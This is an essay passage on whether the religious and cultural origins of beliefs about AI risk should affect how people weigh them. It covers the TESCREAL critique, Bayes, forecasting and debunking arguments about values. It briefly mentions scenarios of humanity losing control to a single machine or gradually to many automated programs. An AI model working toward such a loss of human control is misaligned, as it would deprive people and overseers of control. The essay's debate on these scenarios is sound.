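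The idea that no machine could ever do what a human mind does may have religious roots. In Genesis, God makes only human beings in his own image, and for centuries Christians taught that an immortal soul separates people from everything else on Earth. Leo XIV still explicitly bases his case for human dignity on this tradition. A secular critic who is sure that machines will never truly understand anything may have inherited that confidence from Christianity without believing the theology.

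Suspicion of people who promise a perfect world is just as old. Some early Christians expected Christ to rule an earthly paradise for a thousand years. Augustine was once attracted to this idea but later rejected it, and taught that the thousand years meant the present age of the Church. The Catholic Catechism still condemns attempts to achieve the kingdom of God within history, and calls the political form of "secular messianism" intrinsically perverse. A journalist who exposes the hidden messianism of Silicon Valley is making a kind of criticism that the Church has made for about sixteen centuries. Moynihan similarly remarks that the hunt for heresy is as active as ever in a supposedly secular age, and that people who scorn secular religions often assume they have no religious inheritance themselves.

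At least one defender of effective altruism has responded to the TESCREAL thesis by inventing an even longer acronym for its critics, though some readers asked whether the response was satire. The defender traces hostility to the idea of progress from Catholic and royalist Anglican attacks on Calvinism, through Romantic opponents of the Enlightenment and various literary movements, to the environmental and anti-globalisation campaigns of the 1990s and then to present-day critics of AI.

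It is weaker history than the thesis it answers, because the outline names hardly any of the people or documents that supposedly carried the ideas. It also describes its targets poorly. Gebru and Torres don't oppose technology in general, and a person can object to a few rich men's plans for the future without having been influenced by a dispute about predestination. But it shows well how easy it is to construct such a lineage. Gebru and Torres's point that nobody can fully test a machine meant to do everything would be equally sound if it had a religious or royalist origin.

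Even the formula behind the percentages above has a religious history. It is named after Thomas Bayes, a Presbyterian minister. His friend Richard Price, another minister, published it in 1763 and thought it would help to prove that God exists. Price also believed that human progress was preparing the world for an age of peace under Christ. Insurers and doctors use the formula every day without deciding whether Price's religious beliefs were true.

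None of this makes a bad argument for AI risk any better. If a believer's confidence and a critic's confidence both come from their upbringing, the reader should discount both, return to 30 per cent, and then examine the evidence. People find it much easier to explain away a colleague's beliefs like this than their own, so they are tempted to discount only one side. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, for example, kept his political opinions when his colleague Robert Nozick disagreed with them, partly because he regarded Nozick as biased.

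### Where origins do matter

Moynihan suggests a reasonable ground for suspicion. A theme that was popular long before anybody tested it may still be popular for reasons that have little to do with evidence. This can't show that the theme is false, but its popularity can affect which dangers people notice.

The story of a godlike mind that arrives, judges and either saves or destroys is already familiar. Engineered pandemics could kill a great many people, but Landau-Taylor observes that they have never frightened the public to the same extent, partly because they don't fit so well into the story of a civilisation that dies of its own pride. Stories may distort ideas about AI in the same way. The student who compared AI researchers with evangelicals complains that Ord describes humanity losing control to one machine, when companies are already handing over trading, hiring and firing to many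 ordinary programs. A slow loss of control has no villain and no last battle, so it probably gets less attention than it deserves. The remedy is to study it more, which doesn't require believing less in a sudden loss of control.

Inherited stories can also make people too sure. In the ancient apocalypses the end is certain and close, and secular predictions can easily take on the same tone. The scenario *AI 2027* is a mild example. When it came out in 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for general AI, but their median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2032. Many readers took the title as the date of doom, and the authors had to add a clarification. They do revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, and the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 moved the dates sharply earlier. A reader who notices the story's pull should ask for the whole range of dates and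 the reasons behind it.

Origins matter most when people present values as if they were facts. "The universe is becoming conscious" sounds like astronomy, but anyone who says it usually means that this would be good and that people should help. An experiment can give new support to a debunked belief about machines, as in the step from 30 to 56 per cent, but it cannot show that a galaxy full of minds is better than an empty one. Kahane argues that people often run out of reasons for their values and have only intuition left, so explaining where the intuition came from can seriously weaken their case. He quotes the philosopher Roger Crisp, who recommends asking whether an intuition comes from one's upbringing, an authority or one's own likes and dislikes.

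This kind of argument can easily discredit more than its user intends, though. Evolution explains why people care so much about their own pain and their own children, and it selects for survival rather than moral truth. If that is enough to debunk a value, it debunks nearly all of them, including the wish that humanity should go on existing. Kahane adds that the argument only makes sense if there are objective truths about value for people to miss. If values are simply attitudes, they can't be mistaken. Someone who uses Teilhard or Tsiolkovsky to discredit the dream of filling the cosmos with minds should therefore expect others to use the same kind of argument against the belief that people ought to stay as they are.

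Lastly, a claim's origin matters when outsiders have to take somebody's word for it. Blavatsky's readers couldn't visit the invisible globes, so they could judge only the reliability of her adepts, and it was fair to ask what else might have produced the visions. Outsiders also have to take forecasts about superintelligence partly on trust. People are especially likely to believe what suits their group when a mistake would do them little harm, when their friends are watching, and when the evidence is too complicated to check easily. All of this can be true of a young researcher whose colleagues, employer and social life belong to one small community, and equally of a sceptic in a university department where everyone laughs at the subject. Money may influence either side more than religion does.

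Readers can judge Good's argument about machines that design machines without asking where it came from, because they can follow each step and look for a weak one. Nobody can check Ord's reasoning for choosing 10 per cent rather than 2 or 30 in the same way, because much of it is a trained guess. With a number like that, it is reasonable to ask what the forecaster read as a teenager, who pays their salary and what their friends believe.
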